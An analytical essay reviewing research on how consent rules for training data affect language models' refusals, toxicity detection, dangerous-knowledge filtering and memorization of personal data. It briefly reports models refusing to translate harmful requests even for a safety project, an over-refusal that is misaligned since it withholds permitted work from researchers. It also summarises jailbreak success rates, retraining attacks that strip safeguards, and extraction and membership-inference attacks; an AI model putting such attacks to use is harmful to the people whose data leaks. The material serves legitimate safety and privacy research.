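Neuwinger and colleagues included 43 languages other than English in their safety training and held back 16 more for testing. In Apertus 8B, unsafe answers to translated requests fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the others, so refusal evidently carries over between languages. It carried over poorly to Zulu, where unsafe answers fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and to Hausa, where they fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Neither language has much text online. If owners withheld consent and left less text to train on in a small language, refusals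 in that language might become less reliable too, although no experiment has tested this.

The researchers also replaced generic terms in harmful requests with local ones, such as the name of an extremist group active in the country concerned, and kept the rest of the wording the same. The two versions elicited harmful behaviour about equally often, but of all the harmful behaviours that either version elicited, fewer than half were elicited by both. Some failures therefore depend on whether the model has learned what a particular name refers to. Models presumably learn much of this from local news, and news publishers are among the owners most likely to refuse permission.

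In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how deliberately removing toxic text from training data affects a model's ability to recognize toxicity. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier trained on forum comments to detect profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They then had the models identify toxic text in several collections and, in a separate test, continue prompts likely to elicit toxic language.

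| What the filter removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in identifying toxicity | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Only the most toxic documents | 98% | −0.7% | 0% |
| More of the toxic documents | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Anything even mildly toxic | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Low-quality documents | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% |

As the researchers removed more of the toxic text, the models' output became less toxic, but the models got worse at identifying toxicity in other people's writing. In the last row, removing low-quality documents cut the corpus by more than half, yet the model got slightly better at identifying toxicity, so a smaller corpus can't be the whole explanation for the losses in the other rows.

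Most of the loss under the strongest filter came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. Scores on its two test rounds fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two collections fell by less than two points. The gap remained even though Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples from each collection before testing it. This is one of the few results that support the third premise of the argument against consent rules, that later training doesn't repair the loss. But the models are small and old by current standards, and the large losses appeared only after the filter had removed nearly two-fifths of the corpus.

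Longpre and colleagues also tested removing whole sources, as consent rules do, from a mixed collection called the Pile. Books were its most toxic source, with more profanity and sexual content than the rest, but were also among its best written. Removing books, about 7% of the text, reduced identification of toxicity by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%. Removing Wikipedia barely changed identification but increased toxic output by 4.2%. These effects are modest for the loss of an entire source, but a licence rule that excludes nearly all modern books and most of the web at once could have larger ones.

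### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

The strongest argument for keeping bad text concerns its effect on post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so that a loss of clean text couldn't explain any harm, and trained two models on each mixture.

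They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic: a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and steering. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The table gives average toxicity on a 0–100 scale, measured on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about minority groups. It also gives the models' loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means worse prediction.

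| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, though only barely after fine-tuning on examples. The benefit of steering peaked at around 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that. Li and colleagues warn that 25% is an exaggerated share that they don't recommend, and that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

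Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction, and with too many directions for the space, some have to overlap. The researchers measure the overlap for concept *i* as

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

where each *v* is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest of these values can't be lower than √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)). In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, that gives 0.43.

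The concepts in the toy model had an entanglement of about 0.8. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, but its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, its direction probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. With more examples, the direction overlaps less with the others, and a developer can suppress toxicity with less damage.

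The evidence from the real models is consistent with this but modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. But more of its heads gave very accurate classifiers, and the best heads matter more than the average because steering used only the 30 most useful ones.

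Steering at the same strength doesn't impair both models equally. Under strong steering, the loss rose to 2.88 in the clean model and 3.23 in the 4chan model. Without steering, the clean model was about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely options. Under strong steering, the equivalent number was 18 for the clean model and 25 for the 4chan model, which is a serious decline in fluency. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model is still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and also predicts text much better (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88).

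Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack designed to make models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the other. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. The difference with steering is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance, and steering had also done more damage to the model that resisted better.

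The researchers added 4chan text to a fixed amount of C4, so the models trained on more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, which might account for a little of the improvement. A bigger problem for the argument against consent rules is that the experiment compares some toxic text with almost none, and a corpus restricted by permission would rarely contain so little.

### Dangerous knowledge is a different case

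A model can't reveal a method it never learned, even if someone gets past its refusals. This matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing.

The best test is *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. It used biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself hazardous as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The stronger of its two filters dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. Filtered models scored near chance on questions that required them to supply the knowledge themselves, and matched the unfiltered model on general tests.

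The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the comparison safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

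Filtering training data offers limited protection. The filtered models could still answer a question when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A chatbot with web search could therefore find information missing from its training data, although a person able to run that search might not need the chatbot. One additional safeguard stopped models from using such passages, but every defence failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied relevant text.

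This seems to contradict the results on toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation that it describes as speculative. Toxicity and willingness to comply are general tendencies that require no precise information, so a model can pick them up from almost anywhere, and it may need examples to recognise and avoid them. A laboratory procedure, however, is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents has nowhere else to learn it.

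Hacking probably falls between the two. It depends heavily on general programming and reasoning skills, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product, so a model trained on no text about cyberattacks might still figure out a lot about them. If so, filtering works best on dangers that depend on obscure facts.

A consent rule would keep dangerous knowledge out of a model only by accident. Some scientific and medical publishers refuse crawlers, so the model might lose a little specialist knowledge. But openly licensed corpora contain many research papers and a lot of computer code, which are likely places to find advanced biology and hacking skills. A developer who wants a model without this knowledge has to filter that material out, regardless of consent.

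Developers can also change harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones with explanation and context. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Deleting the page would have removed the history too. The researchers also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and inserted warning tags before harmful passages so that a model trained on the text could learn to steer away from them.

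In Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, filtering, rewriting, refusal examples and tags together cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering scores on standard tests, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. This result doesn't show how much removal alone contributed, and Maini and colleagues conclude that safety is not about censorship. *Deep Ignorance* reports tests in which the filtered versions of these models did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones, which fits the paper's distinction between tendencies and knowledge.

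*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents to an ordinary pretraining mix improved a base model's tendencies, complemented later training, and barely affected general abilities. The method doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the mix. If that holds up, a developer with a restricted corpus could write some of the discussion of good and bad behaviour that the corpus lacks.

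### Permission does not sort harmful text from harmless

The dispute over toxic text matters for consent only if permission rules change how much of it a corpus contains. Opt-outs could well increase its share, since unreliable and hyperpartisan news sites seldom block AI crawlers. Open licensing would remove most anonymous forum posts of the kind Li and colleagues added, because the posters never granted a licence, but out-of-copyright text with the prejudices of its time would take their place.

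*Toxicity of the Commons* measured how much of this older text is toxic. Llama 3.1 scored two million samples from 13 public-domain collections of newspapers and books in nine languages. It rated each sample from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, based on race or origin, gender, religion and disability. A text that mentions a stereotype neutrally scores 0, and one that openly promotes hatred scores 3. Most samples scored 0 in every category. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of samples scored above 0, and no more than about 3% of any collection scored 3. Violence was more common, partly because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event.

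Only a few per cent of public-domain text is hateful, but in a very large collection that is still a lot of material. Removing it is harder than cleaning web text. When the researchers tried a toxicity classifier trained on modern web pages, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to ordinary words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors make filtering harder still. Lists of banned words are no more reliable. In one collection of old newspapers, a word on such lists always referred to a female dog or other animal. Standard web filters could therefore delete a lot of harmless historical text and still miss prejudice expressed in polite, old-fashioned prose.

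Deleting text is also a greater loss when little permitted text is available. The researchers therefore built their own classifier and set its thresholds leniently. Texts with little or no toxicity stay as they are. For the middle group, a language model writes a content warning explaining what is objectionable. It rewrites the worst texts in a similar style without the hatred. The approach resembles that of Maini and colleagues, but the paper describes only the cleaning and doesn't report training a language model on the result. Human annotators also rated only about 15 passages as a check before a language model took over.

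It is an open question whether old prejudiced text can help a model as 4chan data did in the OLMo experiment. A 19th-century editorial and a modern insult may express the same contempt in very different words. A model trained mainly on such editorials might recognize contempt in them but miss it in the modern insult, much as web classifiers failed in the opposite direction.

### Permission for the refusals themselves

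If most refusals come from post-training, a developer who takes consent seriously has to ask where the post-training examples come from. Neuwinger and colleagues documented their sources in unusual detail. They began with 2,500 harmful requests from an existing public dataset and expanded them into many variants. Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote the refusals and the helpful answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, checked them. The preference pairs came from the model under training, which answered the same request several times so that GPT-OSS-120B could pick out better and worse replies.

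The amounts of data are small compared with a pretraining corpus. The main training set held about 208,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which carried roughly a tenth of the weight in training. Around 200,000 harmless requests with helpful answers discouraged the model from refusing everything. A developer could plausibly clear the rights to that many examples one by one, but not to trillions of tokens of web text.

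The terms of the model that writes the examples are one obstacle. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on Llama's output, but anyone who distributes such a model must start its name with "Llama". Neuwinger and colleagues released their dataset under a permissive licence on the grounds that the terms of the models used to create it also allow such use.

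Models that have learned to refuse harmful requests often refuse to translate or rephrase them too, even for a safety project. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this by removing the harmful words from each request, translating the rest and filling the gaps afterwards. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports a similar problem in its comparison of models for scoring old texts. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often than the others, which was one reason for choosing Llama.

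A permissive licence on a model's output doesn't settle whether the model itself was trained on licensed data. Comma's developers exclude text written by models trained on unlicensed data, so they could not use most of these refusal examples, whatever their licence. The same rule would exclude the warnings and rewritten passages that Llama produced for the public-domain collections, even though the original texts are all free to use. Another difficulty is that Maini and colleagues made their refusal dialogues from real web pages. If a page's owner has refused AI training, rewriting the page as a refusal dialogue doesn't obviously make it permissible to train on.

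General instruction data may be harder to replace than refusal examples. Nearly three-quarters of the training weight in Neuwinger and colleagues' main mix came from 1.85 million general instructions and answers, taken from an existing public collection. Without these, the Apertus base model became just as safe but scored 46.8 instead of 67.8 on an instruction-following test. A developer whose only permitted post-training data is refusal examples could end up with a model that reliably declines harmful requests but is not much use for anything else.

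Under the strictest rule, people would have to write the refusal examples, which developers can commission. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that recruiting native speakers for this unpleasant work is slow and expensive, especially outside the major languages. The languages with the least permitted text for pretraining would then probably also get the fewest refusal examples.

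## Memorization in smaller and repeated corpora

Consent rules shrink the training corpus, and strict ones make developers train on the same text several times. Either change could lead a model to memorize more about the people described in that text. Apart from the New York Times test, researchers have studied this with ordinary corpora rather than ones filtered by consent, so most of the evidence is about corpus size and repetition in general.

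### One phone number, three measures

Suppose a web page in the training data lists a plumber's ten-digit phone number. There are ten billion possible numbers, so a model that never saw the page should give the right one a probability of about one in ten billion. A model trained on the page gives it a probability of one in a million.

Extraction, which means getting a model to output text from its training data, fails here. If someone asks for the plumber's number, the model will almost certainly give a wrong one. An attacker would need about a million attempts to get the right number once, and wouldn't know which attempt it was.

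Membership inference means working out whether a record was in the training data. For example, an attacker who already has a number from a web page can check the probability the model assigns to it. If that probability is 10,000 times higher than expected for a number the model wasn't trained on, the page or a copy of it was very likely in the corpus. This can do harm when a record's presence in the corpus reveals something sensitive, as with a collection of patient records.

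Unintended memorization is the information a model holds about its particular training data, beyond general patterns. For example, picking one number out of ten billion takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the model narrows the candidates to one million, picking the number takes log₂(10⁶), or about 20 bits, so the model holds roughly 13 bits of information about the number.

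A model can also reveal a fact it never memorized. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested models on biographies of invented people that were not in their training data. The models still guessed some nationalities correctly from the names alone.

The measures also disagree in practice. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, tried to extract each one, and tested whether three privacy scores could predict which ones would leak. Given one value that leaked and one that didn't, the best score ranked the leaked one higher 69% of the time. A recent membership attack did so 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance, although in a separate audit it had distinguished training records from unseen ones almost perfectly for several models.

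Membership attacks can also appear to succeed without detecting whether a text was in the training data. One well-known test compared Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cut-off with later ones, so an attack could separate them by date. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reviews this problem, citing an evaluation in which the main attacks performed close to chance on the Pythia models and an argument that such tests can't prove a model trained on a particular document.

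### A limit on how much a model can store

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the total amount that language models can memorize by training them on random sequences. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

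With real text, the models memorized individual examples until they reached this limit. With larger datasets, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. A model with no room for more examples can still predict better by learning patterns that many examples share.

Pretraining corpora contain far more than a model can memorize. If a billion-parameter model spread its capacity evenly over 100 billion tokens, it would have 3.6 bits for every 100 tokens, which is about the length of a short biography. Over 500 billion tokens, it would have 0.7 bits. Both are far less than the 33 bits needed to store a phone number. But models don't spread their capacity evenly, and a repeated record can take up far more than an even share.

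Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for how well an attacker can recognise training text from a model's prediction error:

F1 = ½ × [1 + *c₁* × σ(*c₂* × (*r* + *c₃*))], where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

F1 balances missed training examples against false alarms. A perfect attack scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The fitted constants are *c₁* = 1.34, *c₂* = −0.034 and *c₃* = −33.14. They match the researchers' own predictions when *r* is the number of 64-token training sequences per thousand parameters, or equivalently per 3,600 bits of capacity.

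For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 million sequences (128 million tokens), *r* is 20 and the predicted F1 is 0.91. With five times as much text, *r* is 100 and the predicted F1 is 0.56. Cutting the larger corpus by four-fifths would therefore make an attack that barely works usually succeed.

The formula predicts no such change for a large pretraining run. For a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, *r* is above 1,500 and the predicted F1 is 0.5, the same as with 500 billion tokens. Even a consent rule severe enough to cut the data from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion would therefore make no difference to the typical document. However, the formula describes an average over the whole dataset, and the people most at risk may be those whose records are unusual or appear many times.

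### Copies and deduplication

Language models are most likely to memorize and reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that models regenerated a sequence present ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one present once. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models output memorized text about a tenth as often when repeated text was removed from the training data (deduplication). Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorized text was also easier to extract from larger models and with longer prompts. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the best-supported finding in this literature, and notes that careful deduplication often also improves a model's general performance.

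Deduplication doesn't remove every trace of the training data. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a membership attack that uses a model's attention, the pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on when processing text. The attack worked about as well on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated corpus as on those trained on the original. A model can keep a detectable trace of a record without being able to reproduce it, so this finding is consistent with the older results.

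Most older studies relied on duplicates already in the corpus. But frequently copied text also differs from other text in other ways. Licence terms and famous quotations, for instance, are more predictable than private letters. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to insert the copies themselves.

### Hubble's planted records

Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models, which have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, training each size on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Every model has a standard version and a version trained on the same text with extra records inserted, including passages from books, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned each record to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that already contained matching text.

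The copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not reduce general performance. Three extra models, each with only one kind of record, behaved much like the main ones, so the kinds of record probably didn't interfere with each other.

When records were inserted the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion in nearly all the tests. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Larger models memorized records after fewer copies. The table shows how well membership attacks worked on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that the best of four attacks ranks an inserted record above one that was never inserted, so guessing would score 0.5.

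| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.571 | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.686 | 0.530 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.715 | 0.897 | 0.605 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

As a check, the researchers ran the same attacks on the standard 8-billion-parameter model, which had seen none of these records. The attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the records that other models had seen once. Compared with that range, only the larger model's 0.571 on biographies clearly indicates memorization from a single copy.

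It takes more copies of a passage in the training data for a model to reproduce it exactly than for someone to detect that the model was trained on it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies could already be detected from the model's prediction error, but its ability to continue a passage word for word rose only at 16 copies.

Hubble's smaller corpus is a random part of the larger one, so a change in content can't explain the difference in memorization. This makes Hubble good evidence about the effect of corpus size, but it doesn't test the effect of which owners refuse consent. The runs on the smaller corpus also had only a fifth as many steps, whereas a developer who loses text to a consent rule might train for the same number of steps and repeat the remaining text.

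### When a model sees a record

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the records during only one half or quarter of training. When the records appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. Tests during training showed that memorization rose while copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one and then faded. When the records appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of them than when they were spread over the whole run. The researchers therefore recommend putting sensitive text early in training.

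A developer with a small corpus may find it hard to keep sensitive records out of the end of training. If the run goes through the whole corpus five times, every record appears again in the final fifth. The developer could drop sensitive sources after the first pass, but would then have to repeat the others even more. Developers also like to finish a run on their best text, so any personal details in that text would appear at the worst time for privacy.

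### What an attacker could recover about a person

The invented biographies in Hubble list a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random ID. Wei and colleagues tried to recover these details with different amounts of prior knowledge, ranging from the whole biography except for one detail in the easiest attack to only the name in the hardest. The model had to either pick the right detail from a list of 10 to 15 candidates or write it.

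When attackers had the most prior knowledge, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens were close to 100% accurate after 16 copies, but they were much less accurate when attackers had only a name. This is somewhat reassuring, since someone who already has most of a biography gains little from the last detail. But people who know a victim well, such as a former partner, may be the ones looking for a new address or phone number.

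Some details leaked more easily than others. The models could reproduce email addresses in every form of attack. They could complete the random ID when given the rest of the biography, but not from a name alone. Given only a person's name and nationality, they picked the correct occupation from a list less than half the time, even after training on many copies of the biography. Wei and colleagues stress that their simple attacks set only a lower limit on what the models had memorized.

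Rewording the biographies did not hide the details. The researchers trained two further models on differently worded paraphrases instead of exact copies. When the attacker had everything but one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the attacker had only a name and the number of copies was high, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. It had apparently learned the facts rather than one fixed string of words. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions scored no better than chance on the originals, and the 1-billion-parameter model couldn't write out the biographical details at all.

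Deduplication usually looks for matching strings. If five openly licensed articles report the same person's arrest in different words, a filter for exact copies keeps all five. A model trained on them could then learn the person's name and the charge at least as well as if it had seen one article five times.

### Five passes through a small corpus

Suppose two developers each have enough computing power to train on 500 billion tokens. The first has 500 billion tokens of distinct text and goes through them once. The second has only 100 billion permitted tokens and goes through them five times. A third developer goes through the same small corpus once. A record that appears once in each corpus is used five times in the second developer's training and once in each of the others'.

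| | Distinct text | Passes | Times the model sees the record | Sightings per 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large corpus | 500 billion | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Small corpus, short run | 100 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small corpus, repeated | 100 billion | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a record appears *k* times in a corpus of *D* tokens and the developer trains a model on *T* tokens in total, the record comes up *kT*/*D* times in training. Dividing by *T* gives its relative frequency, *k*/*D*, which doesn't depend on the length of the run. Repeating the corpus therefore increases the number of times the record comes up without changing its relative frequency.

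If only relative frequency mattered, the second and third developers' models would memorize the record equally well. Hubble does not test this directly, because none of its runs repeated a corpus. Its closest case is a record inserted four times into 500 billion tokens of text that the model saw only once.

One reason to expect more memorization from the repeated corpus is that the model sees the record again in the last fifth of the run, when it has little time to forget it. Another is that the surrounding text is also repeated, so less new material competes for the model's capacity. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated pretraining led to memorization and worse performance. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that models tend to memorize and overfit after enough repetitions, and describes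 a model that stopped improving when its developers repeated mathematical text for about ten epochs.

Comma's longer run made 16 passes over some sources within two trillion tokens, the same relative frequency as four copies in 500 billion. In the larger Hubble model, the best membership attack on biographies scored 0.69 at four copies and 0.90 at 16. A document in one of Comma's most repeated sources could therefore be only slightly exposed if risk depends on relative frequency, but seriously exposed if it depends on the number of times the model saw the document. Comma is a different model trained on different text, so neither score can be applied to it directly, and its developers did not test for memorization.

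An opt-out rule changes much less. Removing 8% of a corpus raises *k*/*D* by about 9%, even if the developer has no other text to fill the gap. In Hubble, increasing the number of copies from one to four raised the smaller model's score for book passages only from 0.52 to 0.53, so the effect of a 9% increase would be very hard to detect.

### Repetition in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora, so a model has plenty of capacity to store them. Developers also have a reason to repeat them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set of worked reasoning examples could improve a model more than one pass over a larger set, with the same number of training updates. Repetition may therefore help a developer who has permission to use only a few hundred good examples, but it also increases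 the privacy risk to people described in them.

Noor and colleagues measured how many times a secret must be repeated in the training data before an attacker can extract it. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus planted email addresses and phone numbers, which appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker had the text leading up to each secret. The figures are averages over three training runs without added privacy protection.

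| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | Near zero | – |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | Near zero | – |
| 20 | 94.7% | – | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | – | – | 61.7% | 45.8% |

A dash in the table marks an omitted combination. Training ran for up to three epochs, so a model could see a value with ten copies as many as 30 times.

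Each level of repetition used different values, which might have affected the results, so the researchers trained Gemma 2 again with the same 50 values at every level. The share they could extract rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, which shows that repetition caused most of the increase. But the models differ so much that a developer can't rely on any single safe number of copies.

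In other fine-tuning experiments, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *TRAP*) found that models memorized more of each example when the training set was smaller. This held for all three datasets they tested: student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with a patient ID attached. They split each dataset in half and trained one model on each half. If a model gave a secret it was trained on much more probability than the other model did, it had memorized something specific to that record. Memorization also increased with higher learning rates and with training beyond the point where prediction on unseen text stopped improving.

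Stopping at that point removed much of the memorization but protected rare secrets least. In one experiment, the researchers hid 20 examples with random four-digit numbers among 2,000 ordinary job-application examples. The model memorized the numbers far better than when it trained on those 20 examples alone, because the ordinary examples kept the average score improving for several more epochs, which gave the model more time to memorize them. A developer who tracked only the average score would not notice this. The same could happen if a consent rule left a few unusual records in a larger set of ordinary ones, though nobody has tested that.

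Memorization depends on more than the number of copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared memorized sequences with similar ones that the model had not memorized, and found that they differed in how often their eight-token fragments recurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. A restricted corpus of mostly official documents has many standard phrases, so it might encourage memorization even without duplicates. This is a guess, because the finding concerns fine-tuning and fragments could matter less in a very large corpus.

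### Why the danger may be small

Most people's records appear in a pretraining corpus once or a few times, and word-for-word leaks of such text are rare. The attacks in Hubble could barely detect text that appeared once among 500 billion tokens. Commercial developers train on tens of trillions of tokens, though their models are also larger. In the New York Times test, neither small model copied much, and the one trained without opted-out pages copied less. On this view, the risk is already close to zero, and a modest consent rule changes it little.

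That is probably right for the average record and an opt-out rule. It is less convincing for a small, openly licensed corpus that a developer repeats many times, or for someone whose details appear on dozens of permitted pages. A few records also leak easily even when the average rate is low, as in the experiment with the 20 random numbers.

Unlike dilution, removing a record from the training data also ensures that the model can't memorize it, however many times the developer repeats the remaining data. Any fair account of a consent rule has to include this protection for the people whose data it removes.

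The privacy gains and losses from a consent rule might balance. Suppose 1,000 people each have one record in a corpus, and each record has a 1% chance of leaking, so we expect ten leaks. A consent rule then removes half the corpus, including 500 of these records. If a record's chance of leaking is proportional to its share of the corpus, that chance falls to zero for the removed records and doubles to 2% for the other 500. We still expect ten leaks, but they all affect people whose records remain.

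The total number of leaks changes if the risk isn't proportional to frequency. If doubling the frequency more than doubles the risk, as the 2022 study of duplicates suggests, the rule causes more leaks overall. If the remaining records are still too rare for the model to memorize at all, the rule can only reduce leaks. Hubble suggests that the second case better describes a record that appears once in a very large corpus.

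Removal protects people only if it is complete. If someone takes down a page, or their website refuses crawlers, their information may still enter the corpus through a copy on another site, as happened with the republished Times articles. Hubble's paraphrase results suggest that even a reworded account elsewhere could undo that protection.

### Permission does not cover the people described

Most consent rules don't require permission from people named in court records. Alongside the invented biographies, Hubble includes the opening sentences of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the person who brought the case. With 16 copies of a passage in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could complete the person's details almost perfectly from the preceding text. Because the judgments are public, a developer can have the right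 to copy one and still train a model that outputs the applicant's date of birth.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see, correct and erase personal data about them, regardless of who owns the text. Comma's developers removed email addresses and phone numbers from most of their sources. This removes one of the details that leaked most easily from Hubble, but it leaves names, birthplaces and occupations in the text.

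Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li argue in a 2025 position paper, *Privacy is not just memorization!*, that a model could damage someone's privacy even if it had memorized nothing. They say researchers have focused too much on models repeating their training data, and should pay more attention to how companies collect data, what chatbots reveal from a user's conversation or files, and how easily anyone can now use a model to infer private facts from public information.

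Hubble includes a small test of whether models can infer such facts. Wei and colleagues added chat logs under invented usernames to the training data but left out the descriptions of the speakers' personalities. When given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description only slightly more often than chance. When given a description and asked for the username, the best model was right 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. Someone who consents to the use of a chat log might not be consenting to what others could infer from it using a model, and changing the size of the corpus would not settle that question.

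## Privacy of the people whose data stays in

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' notes, and only two patients, Ana and Ben, have a certain rare disease. Their notes are so alike that training on one helps the model diagnose from the other. An attacker has a copy of Ana's note and wants to know whether the hospital trained the model on it. The table gives invented figures for the probability the model assigns to the right diagnosis from Ana's note.

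| | Not trained on Ana's note | Trained on Ana's note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's note in the data | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Ben's note withdrawn | 10% | 85% | 75 points |

While Ben's note is in the data, the model does well on Ana's note whether or not it was trained on hers, so the attacker learns little. After Ben withdraws, a confident diagnosis on Ana's note almost certainly means that the hospital trained on it, so Ben has exposed Ana by protecting himself, even though she did nothing.

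Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization, give the general measure behind this example:

influence of *i* on *j* = performance on *j* after training with *i* − performance on *j* after training without *i*

Both terms are averages over many training runs. When *i* and *j* are the same record, the result measures how much the model memorized that record. Ben's withdrawal raises this figure for Ana's note from 20 points to 75.

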